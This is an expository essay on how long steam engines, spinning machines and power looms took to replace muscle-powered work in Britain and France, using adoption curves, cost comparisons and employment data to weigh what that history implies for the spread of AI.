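# How long machines took to replace muscle-powered work, and what that implies for AI

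## What it means for a machine to replace muscle, and how the time is measured

Mechanization means using a machine to do a task that people or animals did with their muscles. From the 1770s to the 1970s, especially in Britain and the United States, steam engines, electric motors and tractors took over much of the spinning, hoisting, plowing and hauling that most people had spent their working lives doing. Waterwheels and windmills had already ground grain for centuries, so historians also use the wider term "inanimate power" for mechanical power that comes from water, wind, steam, electricity or fuel rather than muscle.

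People now use this history as evidence in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), which does some of the writing, programming, analysis and customer service that people used to do. This change is called cognitive automation. If machines took generations to replace muscle, should we expect AI to take as long to replace mental work? The question is hard to answer, in large part because the time measured for a single machine can change by decades depending on which years are chosen as the start and end.

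### Muscle and steam in the same unit

Most adult men can sustain 75 to 120 watts of useful power for hours, about what an incandescent light bulb draws, according to Vaclav Smil's *Preindustrial Prime Movers and Fuels* (2017). The French physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb had arrived at this range by the end of the 1790s, partly by studying men who carried 68-kilogram loads of wood up 12 meters 66 times a day.

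How long work takes depends on the power available. A strong man needs about 400 hours to till a hectare by hand and about 65 hours with a pair of oxen, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world*.

Horsepower came later, as a way to rate engines. *Horse Power*, an article from The Henry Ford museum, traces the unit to the 1780s, when the engineer James Watt based it on what a horse could do in a normal ten-hour day. Watt's figure was 33,000 pounds raised one foot every minute, or 746 watts. Most working animals produced less. Old records also mix nominal horsepower, which engineers calculated from the size of an engine's cylinder, with indicated horsepower, which they calculated from its measured output. The two can differ a lot.

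John Lienhard's *Steam Engines in England* puts Watt's first engines at about six horsepower, not much more than Thomas Newcomen's first engines some sixty years earlier. Smil's *World History and Energy* (2004) gives an average of about 20 kilowatts across Watt's engines.

| Source of power | Watts | Horsepower | Equivalent in people at 75 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man working steadily | 75–120 | 0.10–0.16 | 1–1.6 |
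| An average draft animal | 600 | 0.8 | 8 |
| A good 18th-century horse | 700 | 0.9 | 9–10 |
| One of Watt's first engines | 4,500 | 6 | 60 |
| Watt's engines on average | 20,000 | 27 | 270 |

So an early steam engine matched a small stable of horses in power. Unlike the horses, it could also run without rest, which the table doesn't show. A six-horsepower engine that pumps day and night does as much work as fourteen horses working ten hours a day.

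But in most kinds of work, a watt of engine power could not replace a watt of muscle power. Newcomen's engine was two stories high and could not follow a plow or carry a sack up a ladder. Even the number of men needed to match a horse depended on the work. According to an 1825 handbook quoted by Smil, three men would do more than a horse up a steep hill, but on level ground one man could exert at most a seventh of a horse's force.

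Not every new engine replaced muscle. Much of the early textile industry ran on water power, so a steam engine in a cotton mill might replace a waterwheel, years after machines had replaced hand spinning. A count of steam engines therefore measures the spread of steam power rather than the replacement of muscle.

### Tasks, jobs and displacement

A task is a single step of work, such as grinding grain or hoisting a bale, and a job is the set of tasks that one worker does. When a machine replaces muscle at some of those tasks, the job ends only if too little work remains to be worth a wage. In the earliest literary mention of a water mill, the Greek poet Antipater of Thessalonica told the women who turned the millstones to sleep past cockcrow. The mill took over their grinding, but Antipater does not mention their other work, so the poem does not show whether any of them lost their livelihood.

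Economists were rather late to make this distinction. *Tasks at Work* (2026) describes how early research on wage inequality assumed that every technology augments workers or capital, making them more productive at what they already do. Such a model leaves out machines that take tasks away from workers. In a model that includes tasks, different machines can affect wages differently.

Displacement, the loss of work to a machine, can refer to a task, an occupation or total employment, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Smil notes, for example, that demand for human labor rose during early industrialization even as machines took over particular tasks, with work ranging from heavy labor in coal mines and ironworks to a mass of tiresome factory jobs, many of which went to children.

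In the economics of growth, a general purpose technology is one that keeps improving, finds uses across many industries and prompts further inventions in them. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. Such technologies are seldom worth adopting without complementary change, meaning changes in other machines, skills, buildings and work methods.

Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs together, and its growth is the part of output growth that added labor and capital don't account for. Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year, labor grows 1 percent and capital grows 2 percent, with labor receiving 70 percent of income and capital 30 percent. The added inputs account for 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 percentage points of the output growth, and the remaining 1.7 points are growth in total factor productivity. A general purpose technology can spread for years before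 it changes this growth rate, because at first it does only a small part of the economy's work and the complementary change is still under way.

### Four dates

A statement like "steam took a century" joins two dates, usually without naming them. There are four to choose from.

Invention is the first demonstration that a device can work. First commercial use comes when somebody first sells the device or earns money with it. Arnulf Grübler's essay on how innovations spread, *Time for a Change*, reports a typical gap of fifteen to forty years between these two dates across several hundred major innovations. For nuclear power, the gap was about sixteen years. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed in 1942 that controlled fission was possible, and the first American plant to sell nuclear electricity, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1958.

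Another milestone is the year in which the machine does half of the work in question. The adoption lag is the number of years from first commercial use to this or any other stated level of use. Some successful technologies never reach half. For example, *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by the economists Manuelli and Seshadri, puts nuclear power's share of American electricity at under 4 percent in 1971 and around 20 percent by 1990, where it stayed.

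The date at which machines reach the halfway mark also depends on what is being counted. In a count of firms, a workshop with one engine and two hundred people working by hand is an adopter, though the engine may do very little of the work. Counts of people who have used an AI system have the same weakness, so a date based on them isn't comparable to the year in which steam supplied half of all power.

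The last date, and the one most people care about, is the year in which employment falls. It can come long after the others or not at all, because employment in a trade equals output divided by output per worker. If a machine doubles what each worker makes and the lower price triples sales, the trade needs 50 percent more workers. Employment falls only when output per worker grows faster than demand. Manuelli and Seshadri's figures show that hours of work on American farms held fairly steady from 1910 to 1930, while tractors were spreading, and then fell by 76 percent over the next forty years.

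The time from a machine's invention to its first sale depends mostly on engineering. The time from first sale until machines do half of the work depends more on costs, complementary changes, law and resistance. What happens to employment after that depends heavily on customers.

The choice of starting date alone can decide an argument about how long a transition took. Thomas Savery built a steam pump in 1698, Newcomen's engine followed in 1711, and Watt patented his improvements in 1769. Counting from Savery instead of Watt adds about seventy years to steam's transition. Even a century after Savery, water and wind still supplied most of England's mechanical power. The choice matters for AI too, because its starting date could be the first research programs of the 1950s or the first widely used chatbots of the 2020s.

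### The S-curve and the 10–90 lag

Between first use and full use, adoption tends to follow an S: slow at the start, fast in the middle, slow again near the end. Grübler finds the shape in canals, railways and cars, and also in the founding of Cistercian monasteries in the twelfth century. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve,

s(t) = S / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where s(t) is the level of use in year t, S is the ceiling that use eventually approaches, m is the year in which use reaches half of that ceiling, and k is the growth rate, which sets how steep the curve is.

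The standard measure of speed is the 10–90 lag, the number of years that use takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. It follows directly from the formula. Use stands at 10 percent of the ceiling when the exponential term equals 9, which happens ln 9 / k years before the midpoint. It stands at 90 percent when the term equals 1/9, the same number of years after the midpoint. The lag is therefore 2 ln 9 / k, or ln 81 / k, and turned around,

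k = ln 81 / lag ≈ 4.39 / lag.

For a lag of 25 years, k is about 0.176. Because the curve is symmetric, the climb from 10 to 50 percent takes exactly half of the lag, 12.5 years. The whole course looks like this:

| Share of the ceiling | Years since 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0 |
| 10 percent | 13.6 |
| 50 percent | 26.1 |
| 90 percent | 38.6 |
| 99 percent | 52.3 |

The early rows are the misleading ones. In the first years of this curve, use grows by about 19 percent a year and doubles every four years, which looks explosive, yet it takes more than thirteen years to go from 1 percent to 10. Both a 25-year lag and a five-year lag start with rapid growth from a small base, but in the five-year case use doubles every nine or ten months. The growth rate can therefore distinguish a long lag from a short one, while knowing only that growth is fast helps very little.

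In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) apply this measure to 1,750 national histories of adoption. Their median k of 0.16 corresponds to a lag of 27.5 years.

The measure leaves out everything before the 10 percent mark, including the years between invention and first sale. Its percentages are shares of the ceiling, not of all the work there is. American nuclear power, for example, has a ceiling near 20 percent of electricity, so its lag is the time it took to go from 2 percent of electricity to 18 percent. The ceiling becomes visible only late, so for a technology that is still spreading, any estimate of the lag depends on a guess about where it will stop. Greene and colleagues also acknowledge that the data mostly cover technologies that succeeded.

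The measured time can also depend on whether the ceiling refers to the full replacement of animals or to the total number of machines in use. Grübler estimates that cars replaced horses on American roads with a 10–90 lag of twelve years, but the number of cars kept growing for decades afterwards as people found uses for them that horses had never served.

### When a machine pays

The logistic curve describes adoption without explaining it. The simplest explanation is a comparison of costs. A machine pays when the wages it saves in a year exceed the yearly cost of its capital, fuel and upkeep:

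wage × hours saved > capital cost + fuel + upkeep.

Capital cost here means the yearly cost of owning the machine, which is the interest on its price plus the value it loses.

Suppose a hypothetical workshop pays two laborers to turn a hoist. Together they work 5,000 hours a year at 10 cents an hour, which comes to $500. An engine that could do the hoisting costs $1,200 and lasts ten years. At 5 percent interest, its annual capital cost is $60 in interest and $120 in wear. Fuel adds $270 a year and upkeep $100, for a total of $550. The owner keeps the laborers because the engine would cost $50 a year more.

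If the wage rises to 12 cents, the laborers cost $600 and the engine still costs $550, so the owner buys the engine even though it has not improved. The two cost the same at a wage of 11 cents. If wages had stayed at 10 cents, the engine's price would have had to fall by 28 percent, to about $870, to make the costs equal.

If the wage later drops back to 10 cents, the laborers do not return. The owner has already paid for the engine, so unless it would resell for a good price, he counts only the $370 for fuel and upkeep, which is well below $500. Similarly, someone who already owns a sound waterwheel or a healthy horse compares only its running costs with the cost of new equipment until it wears out. Grübler suggests that this is why cars displaced horses in about twelve years, since a working horse lasted ten to twelve years, as did a car.

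Buyers can also delay a purchase because they expect machines to improve, as Manuelli and Seshadri show in their version of the rule. If the workshop's owner expects a better engine next year to reduce the value of this one by an extra $100, the yearly cost rises to $650, and even at 12 cents an hour it makes sense to wait.

The rule can produce an S-curve by itself. A workshop with half as much hoisting burns half the fuel but pays the same for the engine and its upkeep, so it spends $415 to save 2,500 hours of work. It should not buy the engine until wages pass 16.6 cents an hour. If wages rise steadily, the few large workshops buy first, then the many medium-sized ones, then the remaining small ones. Economists call this a threshold model because, at any given wage, the machine saves money only for workshops above a certain size.

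Economists disagree about how much of the historical delay costs can explain. Manuelli and Seshadri argue that costs explain a great deal, in the case of the tractor and perhaps more widely. The first American diesel locomotive dates from 1924, but railroads switched to diesel only in the 1940s and 1950s. To explain the timing, they point to better engines and to wartime wage increases that made steam locomotives, which needed more labor, expensive to run. They also report in preliminary work on India that cash machines replaced bank tellers quickly, again because of costs. Other economists attribute the delays to frictions, such as the time people need to learn a new method, opposition from groups who stand to lose, or the difficulty of getting many firms to change at once.

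The two explanations have different implications for how fast AI will spread. If costs determined how quickly machines were adopted, software that is cheap and keeps improving should spread much faster than any engine did. But if frictions were the main constraint, a low price will not be enough to make adoption fast. A long lag is consistent with either explanation, so the most useful cases for distinguishing them are those in which a machine was already the cheaper choice and its likely buyers still delayed.

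## Steam engines in British industry, 1770 to 1870

Through most of the eighteenth century, British manufacturers usually saved money by keeping a waterwheel instead of buying a steam engine. Steam spread slowly in large part because engineers took more than a hundred years to reduce the coal an engine burned for each unit of work. Historians still disagree about how much steam power Britain had by 1870 and how much it contributed to the economy.

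### From mine pump to mill engine

Newcomen's engine pumped water. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum, lifting a pump rod at the other end of a beam. The cold water also chilled the cylinder at every stroke, so the next charge of steam lost much of its heat to the metal. According to *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024), the engine was profitable only at coal mines, where fuel was practically free, and at Cornish tin and copper mines, where drainage was worth a high price. Before 1775 it did most of the draining of coal mines but was rare outside mining and the iron industry, according to *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023).

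Watt's 1769 patent covered a separate condenser, a second vessel where the steam condensed so that the cylinder could stay hot. His first engines only pumped, but in the early 1780s he and a rival, James Pickard, each found ways to turn the beam's up-and-down motion into rotation. Watt also let steam push the piston in both directions, which made the motion smooth enough to drive the machinery in a mill.

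In Cornwall, Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners according to the coal their engines saved. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* describes how the partners compared each engine with an agreed standard for the older type. That standard ignored the engineer John Smeaton's improvements, which had already raised the older engines' performance by 40 or 50 percent, and the omission later became a grievance against the partners.

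The next large saving came from higher-pressure steam, which gets more work out of the same coal but needs a much stronger boiler. Compound engines use the steam twice, first at high pressure in a small cylinder and then at lower pressure in a larger one. Arthur Woolf pioneered efficient high-pressure engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century, but Lancashire mill owners did not adopt them for decades. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, attributes the delay to Lancashire's cheap coal, the mills' need for very reliable power, and the higher cost of installing the new engines. High pressure made economic sense in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s.

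Crafts reports that producing one horsepower for one hour took about 30 pounds of coal in Newcomen's engines, 12.5 in Watt's, 5 with the high pressures of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. (An earlier version, Crafts (2003), mistakenly prints these figures as pounds per year.) Older measurements confirm that the unit is pounds per horsepower-hour. According to the Cornish treatise, Smeaton found in 1769 that fifteen engines at Newcastle did an average of 5.59 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal. Molesworth's *Pocketbook of Useful Formulae* gives the weight of a bushel as 94 pounds, and one horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds (33,000 × 60). The engines therefore produced 2.8 horsepower-hours from 94 pounds of coal, which is about 33 pounds per horsepower-hour.

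Lower coal use made steam affordable farther from the mines. A ten-horsepower engine running 3,600 hours a year would burn about 480 tons of coal at Newcomen's rate, about 200 at Watt's, and about 80 at 5 pounds per horsepower-hour. An owner whose engine burned 80 tons could pay six times as much per ton as one whose engine burned 480 and have the same fuel bill.

Saving coal mattered even more at sea, because coal took up space that could hold cargo. Early steamships burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. By 1870 the rate had fallen to about 2.5 pounds, and Crafts puts the longest profitable voyage at about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s steamers could profitably sail from Britain to California.

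### How much steam power Britain had

In the 1970s, the historian John Kanefsky compiled the standard series for British power from records of individual engines and government returns. Crafts presents it alongside estimates of the annual cost of a horsepower of steam, including interest, wear, coal and labor. These estimates are mostly for a textile mill near cheap coal.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water | Wind | Steam's share | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
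|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | 47% | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% | £4.0 (1910) |

Steam power did not match water power until about 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power. On a logistic curve drawn through the dates in the table, steam rises from 10 percent of the total in about 1776 to 90 percent in about 1871. This 10–90 lag of about 95 years is more than three times the median that Greene and colleagues found.

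British water power almost doubled between 1800 and 1870 and declined only afterwards, so for most of the century steam engines added to water power rather than replacing it.

Changes in cost explain much of the timing of steam's adoption, but not all of it. Between 1830 and 1870 the cost of a steam horsepower fell by 60 percent, and the amount installed grew more than twelvefold. But steam power also grew almost fivefold between 1800 and 1830, when the cost did not fall, partly because good sites for water mills were running out. Bottomley reports that by 1700 mills already occupied nearly every usable site within five miles of Birmingham. A manufacturer who wanted to expand in a town could not always buy more water power at the price existing users paid.

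*Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* also finds that water stayed cheaper than steam per horsepower throughout the nineteenth century. Watt-type engines cost about £24 to £25 per horsepower a year, somewhat more than in Crafts's series, and compound engines cut this to just under £15 by the 1840s. By then water's advantage was small enough that a manufacturer could give it up for a better location.

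### What steam added to economic growth

An engine may be common and still add little to national income, if other machines could have done the same work for nearly the same money. Economists measure this with the social saving, a method that Robert Fogel made famous in a study of American railroads:

social saving = (yearly cost by the next-best method − yearly cost with the new technology) × amount used.

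The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that water and wind could have replaced every steam engine in Britain in 1800 at an extra cost of only 0.2 percent of national income.

Crafts went on to ask how much steam added to the yearly growth of output per worker. His growth accounting has two parts. More engines per worker raise output, and economists weight this growth in engines by the share of national income that their owners earn. Better engines also save resources, which Crafts measures as the fall in the cost of a horsepower times the number of horsepower in use. For stationary engines in 1850–70, the calculation goes as follows:

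- Steam horsepower per worker grew 5.2 percent a year and earned 1.2 percent of national income, which gives 0.012 × 5.2, or 0.06 percentage points a year.
- The fall in costs since 1850 was worth 1.2 percent of national income, which spread over twenty years gives another 0.06 points.

Railways and steamships ran on steam too, so Crafts adds them to reach a total.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total (percentage points a year) |
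|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Crafts concludes that steam took about 80 years after Watt's engine to have a major effect on productivity. People comparing AI with steam usually quote this figure. IMF (2025), for example, discusses how long AI might take and cites Crafts on steam's gains coming only after 1830. Crafts also compares the two in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), which finds that steam, electricity and computing all had large effects after a delay, and that the delay was substantial for steam and electricity.

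The lag is 80 years if counted from Watt, about 140 if counted from Newcomen, and only about ten if counted from the boilers that made high pressure practical in textile mills. Those boilers date from the early 1840s, and steam's strongest period began around 1850. So the long lag mostly reflects how long engineers took to make a good, cheap engine. It is much weaker evidence that businesses were slow to use one once it existed.

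Crafts calls the contribution of stationary engines to growth "always quite modest", and steam as a whole never matched the 0.68 percentage points a year that computing and communications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. But British growth was slow by modern standards. Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by about 0.4 percent a year from 1780 to 1831 and about 1.15 percent from 1831 to 1873. By these figures, steam accounted for about 4 percent of the growth in the first period and about a quarter in the second, mostly through railways.

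These estimates leave out spillovers, meaning benefits to businesses that did not pay for them, such as the advantages of many factories clustering in one city. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards, so including them would probably make the late peak stand out more.

### A new count of engines in Suffolk

Bottomley argues that all of this research is based on bad data. Kanefsky's figures for the mid-nineteenth century rely on the Factory Returns, in which government inspectors reported the engines at workplaces under the Factory Acts. Until 1860 those laws covered only textile mills. The 1870 return was much broader but still left out up to half of British manufacturing employment, along with all flour mills, mines and public utilities.

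Inspectors also missed places they should have counted. They found 630 silk workers in Suffolk in late 1870, while the population census taken a few months later found 1,708. For metal foundries, they reported 47 horsepower in the county of Suffolk but 234 in Ipswich, a town in Suffolk.

Kanefsky knew about many of these gaps and tried to correct for them. Bottomley instead set out to list every stationary steam engine in Suffolk from 1800 to 1870, using the production registers of two local engine makers, newspapers, tax records and trade directories. Where possible, he recorded each engine's location, owner, use, power and years of service.

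About a third of the engines had no recorded power. Bottomley estimated some from other evidence, such as the number of millstones (8 horsepower per pair), and assigned 8 horsepower to the rest because it was the most common rating. Most of the recorded ratings were in nominal horsepower, which increasingly understated the real output of newer engines as steam pressures rose. To convert them to indicated horsepower, he multiplied by 1.5 for engines built before 1850, by 2.5 for those of the 1850s and by 3.5 for later ones. He then reduced the totals to 80 percent in manufacturing and 60 percent elsewhere, because engines seldom ran at full capacity. A brewery engine of 10 nominal horsepower from 1836 therefore counts as 12 indicated horsepower in use.

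Bottomley finds 305 engines with 5,186 indicated horsepower in use in 1870, against 1,792 horsepower in the official return. The two totals aren't fully comparable, because 1,543 of his horsepower were in flour mills and other workplaces that the return was not meant to cover. In the industries it did cover, he finds 3,643, about twice the official figure. With lower conversion factors for the engines built after 1850, his overall total is still 4,627.

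Bottomley extends his Suffolk estimates to the United Kingdom by assuming that inspectors everywhere missed the same proportion of manufacturing power as in Suffolk. This doubles the national figure for those industries. He scales up flour milling and agriculture by population and utilities by urban population, and keeps Kanefsky's numbers for mines, since Suffolk had none. His total is about 3.3 million horsepower, 60 percent more than Kanefsky's 2.07 million.

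Almost nine-tenths of the increase is in manufacturing, and nearly all of that depends on a single ratio from Suffolk, a county with about 0.2 percent of the steam power in the official return. Bottomley regards the estimate as a minimum, because Suffolk was one of only eight English counties to send in a full return and had an unusually diligent inspector. The estimate also leaves out portable engines, which farms used widely. But Suffolk's engines were mostly small and scattered among breweries, builders and workshops, and the great cotton mills of Lancashire were surely harder to overlook. If inspectors elsewhere missed only half as much in proportion as they did in Suffolk, the national total would be about 2.7 million horsepower. Kanefsky's figure is therefore probably too low, but the size of the error is much less certain than the Suffolk count.

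The revision changes our view of which industries used steam more than it changes the dates. In 1850 the official return listed three engines in Suffolk, all in silk mills, while Bottomley finds 66, including in flour mills, paper mills and drainage works. Crafts's statement that large parts of the economy were "virtually untouched by steam" in 1870 looks wrong for manufacturing and doubtful for farming.

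But steam still arrived late. Bottomley can document only 16 engines in Suffolk in 1837. After that, the county's steam power doubled every six or seven years, as cheaper coastal shipping brought down the price of coal. He does not claim that his figures show steam was a cause of the industrial revolution before 1830. If the new total for 1870 replaces Kanefsky's, steam reached 90 percent of the country's water, wind and steam power in about 1864 rather than about 1871. The new total would also raise the contribution of stationary engines to growth in 1850–70 from 0.12 points to roughly 0.18, if their rate of growth stayed the same. Steam's contribution would still peak in those two decades.

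The Suffolk figures suggest a different reason for the timing. Steam use grew rapidly there before high-pressure engines were common in industry, at about the time that coal became cheaper. In a county far from the mines, cheaper coal could lower fuel costs, as a more efficient engine would.

### Work that water, wind and muscle could not do

Bottomley's second objection is that the social saving method assumes water or wind could always have done the work at some extra cost, when often they could not. From 1875, four steam pumping stations with a combined 2,528 horsepower lifted London's sewage out of the city. A better-than-average waterwheel produced 40 horsepower, so the same work would have taken more than sixty wheels, on small tributaries that may not have had a single suitable site.

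The same problem arose on a much smaller scale in 1858, when the market town of Bury St Edmunds wanted to pump in fresh water and its advisers reported that the river did not fall far enough to drive a pump. The town considered using four horses but later bought an engine of about 8 horsepower. It then needed about 20 horsepower to pump sewage away, which ruled out horses because attempts elsewhere to use more than sixteen at once to lift water had failed.

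These examples are good evidence that the social saving understates steam's value. Clean water and sewers lengthened lives, a benefit that national income hardly includes. But the examples date from the 1850s and later, so they add to steam's importance in the period when Crafts already finds it was greatest.

The standard figures rarely cover muscle power. Kanefsky's series compares steam with water and wind, and leaves out the horses that turned mills and the people who worked by hand. In textiles, von Tunzelmann pointed out that inventors developed the major machines for power sources other than steam, so what happened to hand spinners, and to hand weavers after the power loom, is largely separate from the history of steam.

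Most steam power also could not have directly replaced existing human labor. Kanefsky's estimate of 2.06 million horsepower for 1870 equals the steady effort of about 20 million people at 75 watts each, when the population of the British Isles, including children, was 31.5 million. The engines mostly did work that nobody had been doing by hand, or that nobody would have paid for at the price of human labor.

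### Wages and jobs in French industry

Britain has no industrial census from the period that would show what happened to workers when steam arrived, but France has two, from the 1840s and the 1860s. *The Effect of Mechanisation on Labour* (Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf, 2023) uses them to follow 2,614 local industries, such as flour milling in one district or wool milling in another. The censuses include workplaces without powered equipment, so they show at least roughly how steam power related to muscle power.

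| Source of power | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 32.2% |
| Animals only | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Water only | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Steam only | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| Steam and water | 7.3% | 15.1% |
| Steam and animals | 2.6% | 4.8% |

The remaining industries used wind or other combinations. The share using steam, alone or with something else, doubled from about 18 to 36 percent, while the shares using only hand work and only water both fell. Half of the steam users in the 1860s also had water power.

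In the 1830s a Mr. Bouchot, who owned a foundry near Besançon, asked permission to draw more water from the river Doubs. The authorities refused because boats needed the water, so he bought two steam engines instead, though they cost more. To run the enlarged works he had to hire eight more blacksmiths, a foreman and a mechanic.

Ridolfi and colleagues found the same pattern across French industry. Employment grew 122 percent more in industries that adopted steam between the two censuses than in those that did not. Men's wages grew 20 percent more and women's 31 percent more. Revenue also grew faster, and labor's share of it did not change significantly. The proportion of women and children in the workforce did not change significantly either, which is evidence against the idea that owners used steam to replace men with cheaper workers.

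A plain comparison could get cause and effect backwards, since industries that were already growing had more reason to buy engines. The researchers therefore predicted adoption from the distances to the nearest coal deposit and to Fresnes-sur-Escaut, the northern town where France's first commercial steam engine began pumping in 1732. If these distances affected jobs and wages only by making steam more likely, then steam caused the faster growth in places where the model predicts adoption. That condition may not hold, because coal also heated furnaces and vats, which may have given industries near coalfields other advantages. A newer version, *Labour-Friendly Steam Power* (2026), instead uses how well steam suited each industry and how much local energy costs favored it over water. It again finds that steam went with more jobs and higher pay, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of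 the first method.

Both versions measure jobs in industries, though, and do not follow individual workers. If a steam-powered mill took customers from a mill without steam in the next district, the growth of one and the decline of the other would both count as a benefit of steam, even if total employment had not changed. The 2023 study also covers only local industries that appear in both censuses. This leaves out about a third of those recorded in the 1840s, so if competition from steam closed some of them, the results omit those job losses.

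## Hand spinning and hand weaving in Britain, 1770 to 1860

To make cloth, a spinner twists fiber into yarn and a weaver interlaces the yarn on a loom. In Britain, machines took over spinning much sooner than weaving. Cotton spinning machines were so much faster than a spinning wheel that hand spinners could not compete at any wage. The first power looms were slower than a good weaver, and the number of handloom weavers kept growing for decades after mills began to use power looms.

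### The end of hand spinning

Around 1770, spinning was probably the largest employment in Britain outside farming. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* puts the number of spinners at about 700,000, or 8 percent of the population. Nearly all were women, along with some children. They worked at home, often for part of the year, and fitted spinning around harvests and other paid work. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that spinning employed up to 20 percent of women and children.

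*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780. A larger mule needed 1,000 hours by about 1790, and power-assisted mules needed 300 by about 1795. To match the labor cost of a mill in 1795, a hand spinner would have had to accept less than a hundredth of a mill worker's hourly pay. Hand spinning lasted longer in the wool and flax trades because those fibers were harder to spin by machine. Inventors did not solve the problem for flax until 1825.

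Historians disagree about what happened to the spinners. Workers attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, but the attacks stopped after 1779. The usual explanation, which Acemoglu and Johnson repeat, is that weaving grew fast enough to employ the displaced spinners. Schneider finds that this was not true for much of the country. Weaving jobs and cotton mills were concentrated in a few districts, while women had spun in villages almost everywhere.

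There were no unemployment statistics, so Schneider uses more than 200 written sources, chiefly three surveys of local conditions. The writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and reported spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who studied the poor, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. But of the 1,563 parishes that answered an official survey in 1834, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and another 14 percent reported none. All the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 survey had work available around 1770, and more than 40 percent had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, and half reported little or irregular work.

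More than sixty years separate those two surveys. In that time the population grew quickly, and the demand for women's farm work may have changed for reasons unrelated to spinning. The comparison therefore can't show how much work was lost to machines, although several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The low number of factory jobs is stronger evidence. In 1851 textile factories employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 percent of the population would have needed to find other work. Some of them surely did, but the sources don't show how many.

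The sources also don't give a national total for lost earnings. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* finds that the loss probably affected families unequally, depending on who lived in the household and what other work was available nearby. A family with several daughters who spun lost more than a family whose sons could do farm work. The older history *The Industrial Revolution* describes spinning as the mainstay of many households and its decline as a more widespread evil than the weavers' distress.

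### Cheap yarn and the boom in hand weaving

Spinning mills produced far more yarn than existing weavers could use, so manufacturers competed for weavers, and weavers' pay rose. Weaving plain cotton was easy to learn and required only a loom at home. The table combines figures from Acemoglu and Johnson; Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016); Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020); and, for the looms of 1850, Spartacus Educational's *Power Loom*. Earnings are in old pence (12 to a shilling, 240 to a pound).

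| Period | Power looms | Handloom weavers in cotton | Handloom weaver's weekly earnings (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 0 | – | 75 |
| 1780s | 20 in one trial mill | 37,000 (1780); 108,000 (1788) | – |
| 1800–1806 | about 50 in one firm (1800) | 164,000 (1801); 184,000 (1806) | 276 (1805); 240 (1806) |
| 1813 | 2,400 | 212,000 | – |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 240,000 | 99 |
| 1830–1833 | at least 100,000 (1833) | 240,000 (1831); 213,000 (1833) | 75 (1830) |
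| 1839 | – | 135,000 | – |
| 1850 | 250,000 | 40,000 | – |
| 1862 | – | 3,000 | – |

The early figures are rough. An 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook puts the number of steam looms in Great Britain at "not less than ten thousand", fewer than the table shows for 1820. But the decline of hand weaving is clear. Employment peaked between 1820 and 1831, about fifteen years after pay did, then fell from about 90 percent of its peak to about 10 percent between 1833 and 1856.

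### Why a slow power loom paid

A loom holds one set of threads, the warp, stretched lengthwise, and a shuttle carries another thread, the weft, across it. Each crossing is called a pick. A good hand weaver made about 100 picks a minute but spent a third of the working day setting up the loom and mending broken threads, so the average over the whole day was about 65.

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, began work on a power loom after a dinner conversation in 1784. He spent about £30,000 on it and never produced one that made money. His experiments ended after arsonists burned down a 400-loom mill that other investors had built to use his design. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803. It averaged 35 picks a minute, little more than half the speed of a good hand weaver.

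Allen gives three reasons why anyone would buy such a loom. A mill could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a weaver at home worked about nine and a half. Mill owners hired women to run the looms and paid them less than hand weavers earned. Finally, Thomas Johnson's dressing machine, also patented in 1803, coated the warp with flour paste before it went on the loom. Weavers had previously stopped work to do this themselves. With the dressing machine, one woman and an assistant could run two looms.

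A standard 29-yard piece of printing cloth contained 87,696 picks. A hand weaver making 65 picks a minute needed 22.5 hours to weave one piece, and so finished 2.1 pieces in a 47.5-hour week. One of Horrocks's looms needed almost 42 hours per piece, but two of them produced 3.4 pieces in a 72-hour week.

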